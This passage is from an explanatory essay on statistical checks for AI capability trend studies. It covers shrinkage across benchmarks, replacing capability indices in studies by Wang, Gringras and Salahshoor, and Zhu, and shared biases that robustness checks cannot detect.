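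The spread of b_b is as important as *B*. Suppose the lag grows by 1 month a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months a year across benchmarks. If the trends follow a bell curve, the lag is shrinking on about 37% of benchmarks. With enough benchmarks, an analyst could become almost certain that *B* is positive, but the lag would still be shrinking on about 37% of them. A report that gives only *B* and its margin of error would not show this disagreement.

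The model also moves noisy trends towards the shared one. If a benchmark's own trend has a standard error of 2 months a year, the model keeps this share of its distance from *B*:

3² / (3² + 2²) = 9/13 ≈ 69%

If a benchmark has a measured trend of +7 months a year and the shared trend is +1, the model would estimate the benchmark's trend as about +5.2. This adjustment is sensible if the extreme value is partly luck, but it understates the difference if the benchmark really is unusual, as coding may be.

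The bell curve can also mislead. In the four-benchmark example, the lag fell on one benchmark and grew on three, but a bell curve with the same mean (−0.25 months) and standard deviation (8.5 months) would imply that it fell on about half of all benchmarks. An analyst should therefore plot the separate trends before trusting the statistical model. The statistical model may also need an extra term for each subject, so that five coding benchmarks don't count as five independent trends, and an allowance for successive months that repeat the same AI model's result.

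### Replacing the index

When a study relies on an existing index, the analyst can repeat the analysis with other measures. Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then repeated 15 correlations using six other measures. These were two versions of the Arena ratings, the ECI, GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis' coding index and the models' release dates. They studied differences between models rather than trends over time, but the same check works for trends.

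Fourteen of the 15 correlations kept their sign under all six measures. The other was already close to zero. The table shows that correlation and three of the 14 that kept their sign.

| Correlated with capability | Artificial Analysis index | Range under the six other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Circular choices between questions (A over B, B over C, C over A) | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.64 |
| Number of actions with software tools when free to do anything | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
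| Length of essays on any topic | 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Choosing the shorter of two creative tasks | −0.03 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

The first two results hold up well. The essay result keeps its sign, but counting it as a success is generous because a correlation of 0.13 among 20 models is indistinguishable from zero. The six measures also overlap a good deal, since their rank correlations with the original index range from 0.75 to 0.97. Release date measures capability only indirectly.

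A result can pass this test and still depend on which models are included, which replacing the index cannot reveal. More capable models made fewer circular choices between office tasks under all six alternative measures of capability, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.63. But some models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the correlation on the original index was only −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the result with all models included, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them.

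*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far the best model tested in each academic paper was behind the best one available at the time. It then repeated the analysis with Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

| Finding | ECI | Arena | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical paper tests a model below the frontier | Yes, by 10.45 points | Yes | Yes |
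| The gap is growing | Yes, by 4.07 points a year | Yes | Yes |
| The typical paper in a selected group tests a model weaker than a close relative | Yes, by 12.63 points | Yes, by about 112 points | No, the median difference is zero |

The second row is the most informative success. The first finding was almost certain to hold, because a tested model can hardly be better than the best one available. The size of the gap between them is less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess when most of the testing took place, and the typical gap ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 ECI points depending on how long before publication they assumed the testing happened. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the typical gap was 3.52 points.

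The third finding could not have failed on the ECI. The group included only papers for which a related model had a higher ECI and had come out within 90 days of the tested one, so every difference had to be positive. The finding could have failed on the other two indices, and it held on only one of them. Its size was also sensitive to release dates. Most of the pairs consisted of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates were exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, reduced the typical difference from 12.63 points to 8.54.

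Replacing the index also changed the sample of papers. Arena ratings covered 64% of the papers and the Artificial Analysis index covered 55%, so a different result could come from the papers that dropped out rather than from the new index. Comparing all three indices on the papers they all cover would separate the two effects.

Gringras and Salahshoor also planned a specification curve, which plots in order the results from every combination of reasonable choices, but they did not report one. Three periods, four sets of weights and two benchmark sets would already give 24 combinations. If the trend were positive in 23 of them, the curve would show which choices produce the exception. The trend would not be 96% certain, however, because the combinations reuse the same data.

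### When the checks disagree

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task at constant quality, which depends on the price of each token (a piece of text that providers charge for) and how many tokens a model uses. Three versions of the index gave these results for periods ending in July 2026.

| Start | Method | Annual change in price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | One regression for all months | +36% | −46% to +326% |
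| September 2025 | Rolling 7-month periods | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | Rolling 13-month periods | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The price rises in two rows and falls in the third. The start date and the method both change from row to row, so the table can't show which one explains the difference. Every interval includes zero, so all three results could be consistent with no change. An earlier version of the study reported a result for the price per task, but Zhu withdrew it and now concludes that the data do not establish a fall.

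More versions of the index would not have helped much, because Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The index therefore couldn't detect any change in how many tokens a model used. Fixing this would take monthly counts, whatever weights or dates the index used.

### A bias that every benchmark shares

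All these checks look for disagreement within the data, so they cannot find an error that affects every benchmark equally. Suppose the measured change in lag on each benchmark has three parts:

measured change = true change + shared bias + the benchmark's own error

Any weighted average contains all of the shared bias, because the weights add up to 1. Leaving out a benchmark, changing the weights or resampling affects only the other two parts.

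For example, suppose open-weight models really fell 1 month further behind on every benchmark, but their developers tuned them to well-known tests, which made every measured lag 3 months shorter. The measured lag then falls by 2 months on every benchmark. Leaving out any benchmark or changing the benchmarks' weights still gives an average fall of 2 months, and resampling the benchmarks gives an interval of zero width. All of these checks would therefore support the false claim that open-weight models are catching up.

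Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the set, such as new private tasks written after the models came out, or records of how much useful work people get done with them. That evidence must also be relevant to the claim. Zhu's capability scale had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI and ranked models much as Arena's voters did, but Zhu notes that almost any competent measure would pass those tests. They compare only the order of the models, while the price trend depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.
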